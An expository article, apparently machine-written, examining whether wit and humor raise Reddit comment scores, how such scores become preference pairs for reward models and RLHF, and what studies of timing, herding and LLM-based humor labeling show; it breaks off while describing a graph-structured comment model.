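# Humor and entertainment value as predictors of Reddit comment scores

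## How Reddit comments get scores and how scores train reward models

Reddit is a discussion website, launched in 2005, where people post questions, links and stories and others comment on them. Readers vote each comment up or down, and its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes. Researchers have used these scores for years to study what online crowds reward, and more recently developers have used them to train language models. When two comments answer the same post, their scores show which one readers favored, and a model can learn from many thousands of such comparisons what counts as a good reply. This is far cheaper than paying people to compare replies, but it also means that anything that earns upvotes, including a good joke, is treated as a sign of quality in the training data.

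The documentation of the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, a 2023 collection of about 385,000 comparisons between Reddit comments, includes a question from r/AskCulinary, one of Reddit's topic communities (subreddits). A cook wanted to take apart ten pounds of raspberries over a weekend, down to the individual seeds, and found tweezers slow. One reply suggested Pectinex, an enzyme product that loosens the connective tissue of citrus fruit overnight, and wondered whether a shorter soak would free raspberry seeds. Suppose another reply, invented for this example, said "Switch to strawberries, they keep the seeds on the outside," and scored 412 while the enzyme answer scored 57. The joke has wit, meaning humor that comes from what a comment says, but it doesn't help the cook. What would a model learn from that pair?

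A reward model would learn almost nothing from one pair of comments, but from thousands of pairs in which the one-liner scored higher, it could learn that people who ask for help want a one-liner. Whether this happens in practice depends on several steps between the vote and the model.

### Votes, scores and sorting

A thread consists of a post and the comments under it. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) describes a thread as a tree, with the post as the root and each comment attached to whatever it replies to. Top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, are the natural ones to compare because they all respond to the same text. Every post belongs to a subreddit, which has its own rules and readers. Users follow subreddits rather than people, so what counts as a good comment can differ a lot between subreddits.

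Only registered users can vote. Each of them gets one vote per post or comment and can switch it later. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site for scholars of writing, gives the example of a post with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes, which has a score of 8. (Stanford's documentation adds 1 to this difference, so a comment with no votes has a score of 1. The extra point never changes which of two comments is ahead.)

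Facebook users can react to a comment with "Haha", but Reddit users can only vote it up or down (Android Authority, *Reddit karma explained*). A reader who found a comment funny and a reader who found it helpful therefore press the same arrow. Reddit's official etiquette asks users to upvote whatever contributes to the discussion and not to downvote things merely because they dislike them, but nobody has to follow it. Lu (2026) notes in *Advice perceptions and upvote pragmatics* that many users openly vote to show agreement or liking instead.

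Scores also affect which comments people see. Reddit's "Top" setting sorts comments by raw score, while "Best", introduced in October 2009, considers both the share of votes that are positive and the total number of votes. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes a guest post for Reddit in which Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind *xkcd*, explains that a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, a score of 9, can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, a score of 20. According to *New best comment sorting system*, the forum LessWrong copied the method to make good late comments easier to find. The method reduces but doesn't eliminate the advantage of commenting early, and high scores still tend to attract more votes.

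Most readers take whatever order Reddit gives them. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, logged the clicks, page loads and votes of 309 registered users for a year and found that they changed the sort order in only 3% of page loads.

### From two scores to one label

To make a preference pair, a developer takes two comments on the same post and labels the one with the higher score as preferred. In the Stanford dataset, each record holds the post, comment A, comment B, and a label that is 1 if A is preferred and 0 if B is. The dataset includes only pairs in which the later comment outscored the earlier one, to allow for the earlier comment's head start. For the raspberry thread, the record would mark the strawberry joke as the better reply.

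Stanford's documentation describes the label as a measure of which response is more *helpful*. This is the dataset makers' interpretation of the votes. They chose subreddits where they expected readers to value help, which makes the interpretation more plausible, but nobody asked the voters which comment was more helpful. Reducing two scores to one label also discards much of the information that might have helped to check the interpretation.

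The preference label doesn't record the size of the win. A joke that beats an answer by 412 to 57 gets the same label as one that beats it by 58 to 57. The Stanford files do keep both scores next to the label, and the documentation suggests training on the more lopsided pairs because they give a stronger signal. Margins are also discarded outside Reddit data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the ratings to a binary signal for training. Lambert also points out that the chosen reply only has to be better than the alternative shown, so when both comments in a pair are useless, one is still labeled the winner.

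A score also doesn't record why people voted, and this matters more for wit. Lu showed 180 people a mock Reddit page with a parent's request for advice about a family conflict and one of four versions of a reply, then invited them to vote and explain their choice. Of the 147 who upvoted, 56 said they agreed with the advice, 47 thought it valuable and 39 liked it. Finding the advice valuable is the reason closest to helpfulness, and only about a third of upvoters gave it. One upvoter called the reply "comforting but not that helpful". The reasons do overlap, since people may agree with advice because they think it would work.

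Features associated with high scores can improve a reader's impression of the writer without making the answer seem more effective. In an earlier analysis of 6,621 advice comments, Lu had found that higher scores were most strongly associated with praise or encouragement for the asker and information about the adviser's own background. In the experiment's four replies, encouragement made the adviser seem warmer, and background information made the adviser seem more competent. Neither had a statistically significant effect on whether participants thought the advice could solve the problem. Participants who saw both did say they would be more willing to follow the advice, so these features may have some practical value.

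Lu's experiment shows that people upvote for several reasons, and that nobody can tell which from the score. It doesn't show how often people upvote because they are amused, because it tested a single topic, the reply contained no joke, and the fixed list of reasons had no option for "it made me laugh".

Scores also leave out the opinions of people who don't vote. In Lu's experiment, 22 participants declined to vote either way, although some of them had a low opinion of the advice. One wrote, "It does not actually help at all". Abstention is much more common on the real site, where nobody asks readers directly to vote. About half of the users whom Glenski and colleagues followed voted in fewer than 1% of their recorded interactions. These users were volunteers with accounts in 2015 and 2016, so the exact share may not hold today. Readers without an account cannot vote at all. If people who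 enjoy a joke are more likely to vote than people who use an answer, scores will overstate how much the whole readership prefers jokes. That is a conjecture, and testing it would require more than vote totals.

(Glenski and colleagues are better known for a different number: users voted on 73% of posts without first opening the content or the comments. It is tempting to conclude that comment voters don't read either. But a post often sits behind a headline, while a comment's text is right there on the page, so the figure doesn't carry over.)

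For an assistant, helpfulness means how well a reply serves the person who asked. On Reddit, that person has at most one vote on each reply, and most other people in the thread don't have the asker's problem.

### The reward model

A reward model is a model that reads a post and a reply and returns a single number, the reward, which stands for how preferred that reply is. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced so that it outputs a number instead of the next word. The pairs contain no rewards to copy, only winners and losers, so developers need a formula that connects two rewards to the chance that one reply beats the other. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

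$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two replies. The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as $r_A$ increases relative to $r_B$. Because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, adding 10 to both doesn't change it, and a reward is meaningful only in comparison with another.

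Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded winners probable. For a pair in which A won, the loss (the penalty that training tries to shrink) is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the strawberry joke, A, a reward of $r_A = 1.2$ and the enzyme answer, B, a reward of $r_B = 0.2$. The difference is 1, so the model's probability that the joke wins is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 0.731$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. Because the joke did win, the loss is small and training widens the gap only a little. If the rewards had been reversed, the joke's probability would have been 0.269 and the loss 1.313, and training would have pushed the joke's reward up and the answer's down almost three times as strongly. The loss depends only on the two rewards and the label for which comment won, so it doesn't measure whether either comment helped anyone.

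Suppose many threads each contain a joke and a careful answer, the joke wins in 60% of them, and nothing in the text shows which ones. By the same formula, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the joke a 0.6 probability of winning, which means a reward gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap therefore reflects how *consistently* jokes win across threads, not how many votes they win by. Jokes that always finish one vote ahead would produce a larger gap than jokes that win by hundreds of votes in 60% of threads and lose in the rest.

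The Bradley-Terry formula may not suit this job. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that it was originally used to match players in games, and that its success with text still needs explaining because developers compare each reply with only a few others. A chess player builds up a rating over many games, but a Reddit comment may appear in only a handful of pairs, so the reward model has to judge new replies by features they share with old ones. Wit could be one of those features, but so could length, tone or vocabulary. If jokes tend to be short, a model might give high scores to short comments and appear to be rewarding humor.

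### Training the policy

Developers use the reward model to train a second model, the policy, which is the language model that answers users. For each of many prompts, the policy writes replies, the reward model gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes high-reward replies more likely and low-reward replies less likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts too far from the model it started as, because the reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training pairs. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives." The policy gets better at earning reward, which makes it more helpful only to the extent that higher-reward replies are more helpful.

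Small preferences can grow at this stage. With the usual form of the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of one reply over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the gap of 0.41 from above and an assumed $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds of a joke over a careful answer rise by a factor of about 58. A starting model that joked in 1% of its replies would joke in about 37% of them if training reached this ideal. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal, and real replies don't divide neatly into two kinds, so the 37% isn't a forecast. But it shows why a mild preference in the votes could still matter in the finished model.

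### Where the chain could break

The worry about witty training data runs together three questions that need different evidence.

Scored comments can show whether Reddit readers favor wit when they vote, provided that the comparison accounts for timing, position and subreddit. Jokes might do very well in a general chat community and badly in one where moderators delete them.

Developers include only some subreddits in their datasets and drop many comments. Even if Reddit as a whole strongly favors jokes, that preference could mostly vanish from a dataset of engineering and medical questions. Finding out requires looking at the pairs themselves.

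A reward model trained on a dataset full of winning jokes may have learned to favor brevity rather than wit. The cleanest test is to give it two replies with the same information and roughly the same length, only one of them funny, and compare the rewards. Even if the funny reply gets a higher reward, the policy may not become funnier, because training can only reinforce jokes that the policy writes. Checking this requires comparing the policy's own replies before and after training.

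## What predicts a comment's score: timing, position and text

Most Reddit comments get no votes from anyone but their author. *Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) reports that slightly more than half of all comments have a score of exactly one, and only 5% score lower. A high score is therefore unusual, and a comment needs readers to get one. The number of readers depends on when the comment is posted and what it replies to, so two equally good comments can get very different scores. To judge how much humor contributed to a joke's score, a researcher needs to know how an ordinary comment would have scored at the same time and position.

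Three studies from 2015 to 2017 tried to separate the effect of a comment's position on its score from the effect of its wording. Their models are crude by today's standards, and newer language models extract more information from the text, but the older studies examined timing more closely.

### Ranking comments that arrive together

Jaech and colleagues downloaded threads from six subreddits at least 48 hours after each post, when most of the commenting was over. They took lists of ten consecutive comments and trained a model to rank each list by final score. Because the comments in a list came from the same discussion and were written within a short window, neither the topic nor a long head start can explain why one outscored another. The model learned by predicting which of two comments scored higher, much as a reward model does.

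Their baseline used no text at all. It had only each comment's timing and the structure of the discussion around it. They then added seven groups of features:

- Informativeness: word counts, named people and places, links, and word sequences that hadn't appeared before.
- Relevance: how closely the comment matches the post, its title and the comment it replies to.
- Mood: the sentiment of each sentence, plus word lists for politeness, argumentativeness and profanity.
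- Word classes: punctuation, parts of speech and similar counts.
- Community style: how much the wording resembles that of each subreddit.
- Predicted response: a guess from the words at whether the comment would get a reply, and whether readers would react well.
- Reputation: the author's record of high-scoring comments, whether the author started the thread, and any "flair", a badge next to the username.

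None of the groups measures humor. Word counts fall under informativeness, so a long comment is counted as informative whatever it contains.

The main measure was precision at one, the share of lists in which the model's first choice had the highest score. Random guessing is right more than 10% of the time because comments often tie.

| Subreddit | Random guess (%) | Structure and timing (%) | All features (%) | Change from adding text and reputation |
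|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askscience | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.3 | +3.5 |
| r/Fitness | 19.4 | 22.1 | 27.3 | +5.2 |
| r/politics | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.4 | +1.7 |
| r/AskWomen | 17.6 | 24.9 | 28.0 | +3.1 |
| r/AskMen | 18.2 | 31.4 | 29.1 | −2.3 |
| r/worldnews | 15.4 | 24.5 | 23.3 | −1.2 |

Averaged over the six subreddits, precision rises from 17.5% for guessing to 24.9% with structure and timing, and to 26.6% with all features. Structure and timing therefore account for about four-fifths of the improvement over guessing, even though the short window had already removed most of the differences in timing. A second measure, which gives credit for getting the whole order roughly right, rose only from 0.618 to 0.625 with the addition of text. Medvedev and colleagues call the gain from language marginal in their survey, and the gain from text alone may be even smaller, since the full feature set also includes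 the author's reputation.

The text features that helped varied by subreddit. Informativeness and relevance improved the ranking in every subreddit except r/AskMen and r/worldnews. Mood, word classes and community style improved it in some subreddits and worsened it in others. Reputation mattered most in r/askscience, but even there the participant with the best record wrote the top comment in only 9.3% of threads.

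Readers may care about wording more than these results suggest. The full model still missed the top comment in almost three lists out of four, so most of what decides the winner is either luck or something the features don't capture. Wit could easily be part of it. The model counts words and looks up sentiment, so it registers the strawberry joke from the raspberry thread only as a short sentence about fruit. Its accuracy on pairs was also modest. When choosing the higher-scoring of any two comments from the same list, it was right 59.1% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

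### Where text adds to the prediction

In *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions*, Fang, Cheng and Ostendorf (2016) dropped the short window and used whole threads from r/AskMen, r/AskWomen and r/politics. They sorted comments into eight levels. Comments with a score of 1 or less form level 0, those below the median of the remainder form level 1, and the halving continues up to level 7, which holds the few highest-scoring comments. For each level from 1 to 7, the model predicted whether a comment reached it.

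The model's inputs were each comment's depth in the thread, the time since the post and since the parent comment, the number of replies, and the size and height of the discussion below it. From these, it learned a handful of typical situations, which the paper calls conversation modes. One mode in r/AskWomen consists of comments made at the end of a discussion, when few readers remain. The high-scoring modes consist mostly of early comments with many direct replies.

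Fang and colleagues evaluated the predictions with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a model finds most of the target comments with few false positives. Structure and timing alone gave an F1 of 47.0 in r/AskMen, 51.0 in r/AskWomen and 50.3 in r/politics, compared with 11 to 17 for guessing from the overall distribution of levels. The most effective method of adding the text raised the three results by one to two points, to 48.7, 53.1 and 51.3.

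The most effective method was a gate, a learned number that scales the influence of the text according to the situation. The text had the least influence in situations where high scores are common. Compared with its weight in low-scoring situations, its weight was about 0.86 in medium-scoring ones and between 0.66 and 0.76 in high-scoring ones. Fang and colleagues suggest that people in busy parts of a thread tend to endorse what others are endorsing, which makes the details of a comment less important.

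There is another explanation, and it matters for jokes. The structural features include replies, and people reply *because of* what a comment says. If a good joke draws twenty replies, its success already shows in the reply count and the model has less need of the text. The strong results without text therefore don't show how much of a score was settled before anyone read the words. They do show that arriving late and going unanswered goes with a low score. (A later model for the same task still guessed too low for jokes, as Medvedev and colleagues report.)

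### Eleven subreddits, eleven patterns

In *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017) took about 10,000 threads from each of 11 subreddits over six months of 2013. They fitted a simple linear model to predict each comment's score, then checked how often the comment it ranked first was actually first. Every model in the table included the time between post and comment, as well as the features named. "Sentiment" also covers emotion words, certainty and how subjective the comment sounds. "Content" covers length, readability, pronouns, swearing and slang.

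| Subreddit | Sentiment (%) | Relevance (%) | Content (%) | All three (%) | High scorers tend to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/4chan | 68.2 | 54.4 | 58.8 | 64.3 | later |
| r/AskHistorians | 66.7 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 52.8 | earlier |
| r/AskReddit | 25.4 | 25.1 | 19.0 | 19.3 | later |
| r/askscience | 41.2 | 25.3 | 36.8 | 45.6 | earlier |
| r/Bitcoin | 46.5 | 42.6 | 38.8 | 40.7 | earlier |
| r/conspiracy | 64.3 | 51.0 | 61.8 | 56.3 | earlier |
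| r/news | 67.9 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 54.1 | later |
| r/science | 50.2 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 51.0 | later |
| r/todayilearned | 71.4 | 64.6 | 64.7 | 62.7 | earlier |
| r/worldnews | 67.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 60.1 | earlier |
| r/worldpolitics | 72.2 | 49.1 | 57.3 | 61.5 | earlier |

Sentiment was the most useful of the three feature groups in all 11 subreddits, and in nine of them it worked better alone than all three combined. To see whether each feature was associated with higher or lower scores, Horne and colleagues compared comments above the 90th percentile with those below the median. Relevance to the post was the only feature associated with high scores in every subreddit. High-scoring comments were more objective in r/AskHistorians, r/askscience and r/science. They were more analytic and less negative in both r/worldnews and r/worldpolitics, although r/worldnews has strict moderators and r/worldpolitics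 allows almost anything. Readers of r/news preferred less emotional comments that sounded more authentic and less analytic. In r/AskHistorians and r/askscience, where people explain things to outsiders, high-scoring comments used more common words and repeated them more, while in r/science and r/Bitcoin they used more technical vocabulary.

In the expert subreddits, high-scoring comments used fewer of the words most typical of the subreddit. Horne and colleagues suggest that low-scoring comments may have recycled old memes and jokes, but they favor the explanation that high-scoring comments brought new information. They counted common words and didn't identify jokes, so the result can't show which explanation is right.

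The two tasks are too different to support Horne and colleagues' claim of a large advance over Jaech and colleagues, even though the precision figures are two or three times as high. Jaech's lists always held ten comments from one short window, while Horne's threads could have as few as five comments, where a blind guess is right one time in five.

A model that used only the time of each comment found the top comment in 0.0% of threads in all 11 subreddits. Even random guesses would find some, so this baseline was either systematically backwards or broken, and it can't support the paper's claim that timing alone is a poor guide. The finding that late comments do better in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/4chan and r/news may not hold within a thread, because the comparison seems to pool comments from all the threads in a subreddit. Popular threads run longer and attract more voters, so a late comment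 in a popular thread can outscore an early one in a thread few people read, even if lateness doesn't help within either thread. Horne and colleagues suggest that lateness might help in r/AskReddit because a post there can stay on the front page all day and draw several waves of readers.

### What a single early vote does

Prediction can't show that exposure causes high scores, because good comments also attract attention. Links posted more than once give a hint, since the content stays the same. Medvedev and colleagues cite a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. But the time of day and the audience changed between submissions, so the clean test is to assign votes at random.

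For *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor spent five months randomly altering the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news site that resembles Reddit, which they couldn't name for legal reasons. According to MIT News, a comment that began with a planted positive rating was 32% more likely to get an upvote from the next viewer, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Planted negative ratings had no lasting effect overall, because sympathetic upvotes canceled out the further downvotes they drew.

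A planted vote could produce the 25% effect by bringing out different voters or by changing what the same voters think. Taylor (2013) writes in his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that there was little sign of the first and good evidence of the second, though the planted votes also drew attention and increased voting. The site ranked comments by recency, so a better position can't explain the result.

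The effect appeared under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, general news or "fun". These labels describe the stories, not the comments, so a joke under a political story counted as politics. The lack of an effect under "fun" therefore doesn't show that funny comments are exempt from it.

On Reddit, votes also move comments up and down the page. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly gave new Reddit posts and comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote between September 2013 and January 2014, then recorded their final scores four days later. They removed their own vote before comparing scores. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average. It did not significantly raise the average for comments, although tests comparing the whole distribution of scores did find a difference,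 which faded when the vote was delayed by an hour. A downvote cut the final score of comments by 37.4%.

The difference from the news site may come from how Reddit displays comments. It showed only the top 200 by default, so in a large thread one early downvote could push a comment out of sight. An upvote helps a comment less if it is already visible, for instance because it replies to a popular one. Glenski and Weninger didn't record the comments' positions, so they couldn't check either explanation.

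The comment experiment also has a problem with its group sizes. Each comment had an equal chance of landing in any group, so the groups should be within several hundred comments of one another, but they contain 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 controls. Something else influenced which comments ended up in the data, and if it also influenced scores, the 37.4% figure could be wrong. The three groups of posts are about equal in size, so the result for posts is more reliable.

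On a site that ranks by votes, a planted upvote both sends the author a signal and changes how much attention the post gets, as *Good Question!* (2026) notes about its own experiment with random upvotes on Stack Overflow. The distinction hardly matters for preference data, because either way the score includes votes that weren't due to the text alone. This can also hurt jokes, because if the first reader finds a joke out of place and downvotes it, many later readers may never see it.

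### Language models as score predictors

Current research uses language models instead of hand-built features. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) assembled 75,000 comments written in 2016 and 2017 in 15 subreddits. Half had scores in the top 5% of their subreddit, and half were below the 70th percentile. They evaluated models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

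The best result, 0.74, came from ModernBERT, a text-reading model trained separately for each subreddit. Training it once on all 15 gave 0.73. Two small language models reached about 0.65 from the comment alone and about 0.70 with the parent comment included, probably because a comeback is hard to judge without the remark it answers. General chat models did worse when simply asked for a prediction. GPT-4o reached 0.62 at best and GPT-5-mini 0.57. With plain instructions, such models rejected more than 80% of the comments that readers had voted up, including witty ones. Newer chat models might do better.

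So text carries more information about scores than the models of 2015 could extract. It is hard to say how much more, because 0.74 comes from an easier task. Goyal and colleagues left out the comments between the 70th and 95th percentiles, and they didn't match comments by thread or time. They acknowledge that timing, visibility and bandwagon voting all affect their labels. A model can pick up some of these influences from the words. For example, if early comments tend to respond to the headline and late ones to other comments, a model could perform well by recognizing early comments. The dataset also drops comments of five tokens or fewer (a token is a word or piece of a word), which removes the shortest one-liners.

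### Why jokes are a special problem

A joke can take seconds to write, while a careful answer may take half an hour. If jokes are therefore posted earlier, they get more views and votes even if nobody prefers them. None of these studies measured whether jokes are posted earlier than answers, so this is an assumption, but the effect could be large.

Suppose 1,000 people read an early comment and 200 read a late one, and 5% of readers upvote whatever they see. Early comments finish with 50 upvotes and late ones with 10. Now suppose 80% of jokes are early and 80% of answers are late. Jokes average 42 upvotes and answers average 18, although readers like them equally. Turned into preference pairs, the result is even more lopsided. When a joke and an answer come from the same thread, and the timing of one doesn't depend on the other, the joke wins 64% of the pairs, the answer wins 4%, and the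 rest tie. A reward model would see jokes winning 94% of the decided pairs. (Stanford's rule that the later comment must be the winner would throw out all of these pairs.)

To attribute a joke's score to its humor, a study has to compare it with a serious reply to the same post or comment, posted at nearly the same time. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search tool, relates each comment's rank within its thread to ten features of its language. This removes differences between threads, but an early joke and a late answer in the same thread still had different audiences.

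Comparisons also need to hold the author's standing equal. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) did this for posts, not comments, in *The Language of Approval*. They compared posts within the same subreddit whose authors had similar records, and adjusted for account age, day and hour. Readable posts did better, while tentative or excessively informal ones did worse, so the features that make a post punchy don't all help it. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the wording and the score, and they acknowledge that no test can confirm this.

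A study of humor's effect on scores should not hold fixed a comment's final position on the page or its number of replies, because both are partly results of readers liking the comment. Holding them fixed would subtract some of the joke's real appeal, which is the problem with reading Fang's results as a measure of how little words matter. The study should instead match comments on the position they had when they first appeared.

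Even a perfectly matched comparison of a joke and an answer can't separate the joke's appeal from the herding that follows. If slightly more of the first readers upvote the joke, later readers see it with a higher score and perhaps in a better position, so a small preference can grow into a wide margin. Measuring the preference itself would require showing readers the same joke and answer in random order with the scores hidden.

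## Jokes, puns and snark in high-scoring comments

Testing whether jokes earn high scores requires a definition of a joke that includes the ones that fell flat. If only comments that made people laugh counted, jokes would appear to do well no matter what readers prefer. The definitions below are therefore based on how a comment works and what its author seems to be attempting, not on how readers reacted.

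### Kinds of humor, and some hard cases

A *joke* is a remark meant to amuse. Most jokes work by breaking an expectation, which humor scholars call incongruity. Schneebeli (2025) notes in *Humour appreciation in the subreddit r/wheredidthesodago* that some scholars consider incongruity the least disputed idea in their field. The strawberry joke is a good example because the cook expects advice about raspberries and gets a different fruit.

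A *pun* is a joke that depends on a word with two meanings or two words that sound alike. "Sounds like a seedy business" would be a pun in the raspberry thread. A *running reference* repeats or adapts a line that regular readers already know, and recognizing it is most of the fun. If people in r/AskCulinary started answering every question about fruit with "Have you tried strawberries?", regulars would recognize the running reference, but newcomers would think it was bad advice.

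*Sarcasm* means saying something the speaker plainly doesn't believe, often the opposite of their real view, to criticize or mock. *Snark* covers sarcastic or mocking remarks aimed at a person or a view, whether or not anyone finds them funny. These categories overlap, since a pun can be sarcastic and a running reference can mock someone.

Suppose someone asks how to chop onions without crying, and a reply says, "Put them in the freezer for fifteen minutes first. They're less emotional when they're cold." Chilling onions does help, so the reply is both a correct answer and a joke. A study that sorts comments as either funny or informative would have to misclassify it. Nor can researchers tell from the comment's score whether voters liked the tip or the joke.

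Suppose someone claims that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain, and someone else replies, "Right, that's why Everest is so famous for its quick pasta." The reply is a sarcastic joke at the expense of another person's claim, so it counts as snark. It also corrects the claim, because water boils at a lower temperature at altitude and pasta takes longer to cook. But readers have to work that out themselves, so the reply is less informative than one that states the fact.

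"What a brilliant question. Did you come up with it all by yourself?" is sarcasm and snark even if nobody laughs. It is also a joke if the commenter wanted to entertain other readers, but readers can't tell that from the text alone. "You're an idiot" is an insult but not snark, because it contains no sarcasm or mockery. Software that detects rudeness would catch the insult but could easily miss the sarcastic comment, so a measure of rudeness is a poor substitute for a measure of snark.

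### Humor among 16,000 top comments

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues counted how often humor appears in high-scoring comments. They took 100 comments from each of 80 subreddits for 2016 and another 100 from each for 2022, or 8,000 a year, all scoring above the 95th percentile for their subreddit. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, each comment along with the comment it replied to and a description of the subreddit, and asked for one to three keywords for the qualities that might have led to the upvotes. GPT-4o could also answer "N/A" for a comment that seemed to deserve downvotes.

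This produced 249 different keywords for 2016 and 393 for 2022. The researchers merged similar ones, first with clustering software and then by hand, into 64 labels for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Three labels were especially common.

| Label | 2016 comments | 2022 comments | Subreddits in 2016 | Subreddits in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor | 4,064 (51%) | 2,721 (34%) | 80 | 79 |
| Relatable | 3,834 (48%) | 3,918 (49%) | 77 | 75 |
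| Concise | 2,276 (28%) | no count given | 80 | between 20 and 60 |

In 2022, r/legaladvice was the only subreddit with no humor label. The subreddits with one include r/AskHistorians, r/askscience and r/depression, where jokes might seem out of place. But the paper sets no minimum number of humorous comments, so a single joke in a sample of a hundred may have been enough for a subreddit to get the label.

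The label "relatable" describes comments in which readers recognize their own experience. In one example from r/television, a commenter explains that past partners have left them unable to trust their gut feelings about cheating. The label was about as common as humor in 2016 and more common in 2022. Many of the comments readers upvote are therefore entertaining or comforting without being jokes.

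GPT-4o judged which comments were "concise", and nobody checked its judgments against word counts. The example from r/2007scape, a subreddit about an online game, is a dry remark about "ignoring people out of existence", which could also have been labeled humor. The result for 2022 also depends on the model. When Goyal and colleagues repeated the labeling with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, "concise", humor and "relatable" each appeared in at least 60 subreddits in both years.

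The humor label covers every kind of joke. The final lists have no separate labels for puns, sarcasm or running references, so the counts can't show which kinds of humor are common. In an example from r/Android, someone sarcastically praises a phone, and the person replying plays along as "Tim Google", a twist on the name of Apple's Tim Cook, then says they really do like the design. The label doesn't separate the joke in that reply from the sincere opinion.

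### How far to trust the labels

To check GPT-4o's labels, two people read 160 of the 2022 comments, two from each subreddit. On average, they judged that 77% of the labels fitted. Their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They disagreed most about "relatable", and excluding that label raises the figure to 0.73.

The 77% is an average over all labels, and the two readers checked no comments from 2016, so the accuracy of that year's humor labels could be higher or lower. If it were also 77%, about 3,130 of the 4,064 humor labels from 2016 would be right, or 39% of that year's comments. The true share of jokes could still be larger, because the readers judged only the labels GPT-4o had assigned and didn't look for jokes it had missed.

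The prompt instructed GPT-4o to suggest why a comment had received many upvotes, which may have biased it toward finding humor. A model told that a comment succeeded may classify an ambiguous line as a good joke, when it would have classified the same line as off-topic in a comment that failed.

Goyal and colleagues warn against treating the drop from 51% to 34% as a decline in humor, because they labeled only a sample from each year. Sampling error alone could hardly produce a 17-point gap between two samples of 8,000, but the labeling method could. GPT-4o could give each comment at most three keywords and was told to reuse keywords from a running list of earlier ones where possible. That list grew to 393 keywords for 2022, compared with 249 for 2016, so GPT-4o had more alternatives to humor when labeling the 2022 comments.

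The sample also differs from the comments that developers would use for preference pairs. Each comment came with the comment it replied to, so the sample seems to leave out top-level comments. Replies further down a thread may contain more banter, which would make humor look more common than it is among direct answers to a post. But the researchers also discarded comments that moderators had removed, which in a strict subreddit could include jokes that had gained upvotes before removal.

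### The missing low-scoring comments

Even with perfect labels, the counts wouldn't show that jokes raise scores, because GPT-4o labeled only high-scoring comments. If half of all Reddit comments are jokes, we would expect about half of the high-scoring ones to be jokes even if joking had no effect on scores. The share of jokes among high-scoring comments needs to be compared with the share among low-scoring ones.

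An odds ratio is a convenient way to make that comparison. If $p_H$ is the share of jokes among high-scoring comments and $p_L$ is the share among low-scoring ones, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_H/(1-p_H)}{p_L/(1-p_L)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means jokes are equally common in the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. A value above 1 means a joke has better odds of being in the high-scoring group than another comment does. Combining the 51% from 2016 with invented shares for low-scoring comments gives widely varying odds ratios.

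| Jokes among high-scoring comments | Jokes among low-scoring comments (invented) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 25% | 3.12 |
| 51% | 45% | 1.27 |
| 51% | 51% | 1.00 |
| 51% | 60% | 0.69 |

The published count is compatible with every row, including the last, where jokes are at a disadvantage. In the 45% row, jokes have a small advantage. If 5% of a subreddit's comments were high-scoring and 70% were low-scoring, and we ignored the rest, a joke would have a 7.5% chance of being in the high-scoring group, compared with 6.0% for any other comment.

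The missing comparison would have been cheap. Labeling all 16,000 comments cost about $50, and the researchers had already collected low-scoring comments from the same subreddits for another part of the paper. However, they wanted to describe what communities reward, and they acknowledge that the study can't explain why some comments do better than others. A study of humor's effect would need to label both high- and low-scoring comments, using a prompt that doesn't reveal the scores, and account for timing.

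### Jokes that outscore a model's prediction

Another approach is to predict each comment's score from its circumstances and then compare the prediction with the actual score. If jokes regularly score higher than predicted and other comments don't, readers are probably responding to something about jokes that the circumstances don't explain. This is better evidence of a humor effect than a count of jokes among top comments, because it uses comments at every score level and compares each joke's score with that of a typical comment in the same circumstances.

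Zayats and Ostendorf (2017), in *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM*, built a model that could support such a test. They collected about four million comments from r/AskMen, r/AskWomen and r/politics, and trained the model on 60% of the threads. It sorted comments into the same eight score levels that Fang and colleagues used, from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest). One version used only a comment's circumstances, such as its timing, depth in the thread and number of replies. A second version added the comment's words and passed information down the thread from earlier comments. The full version also passed information back up from the replies.

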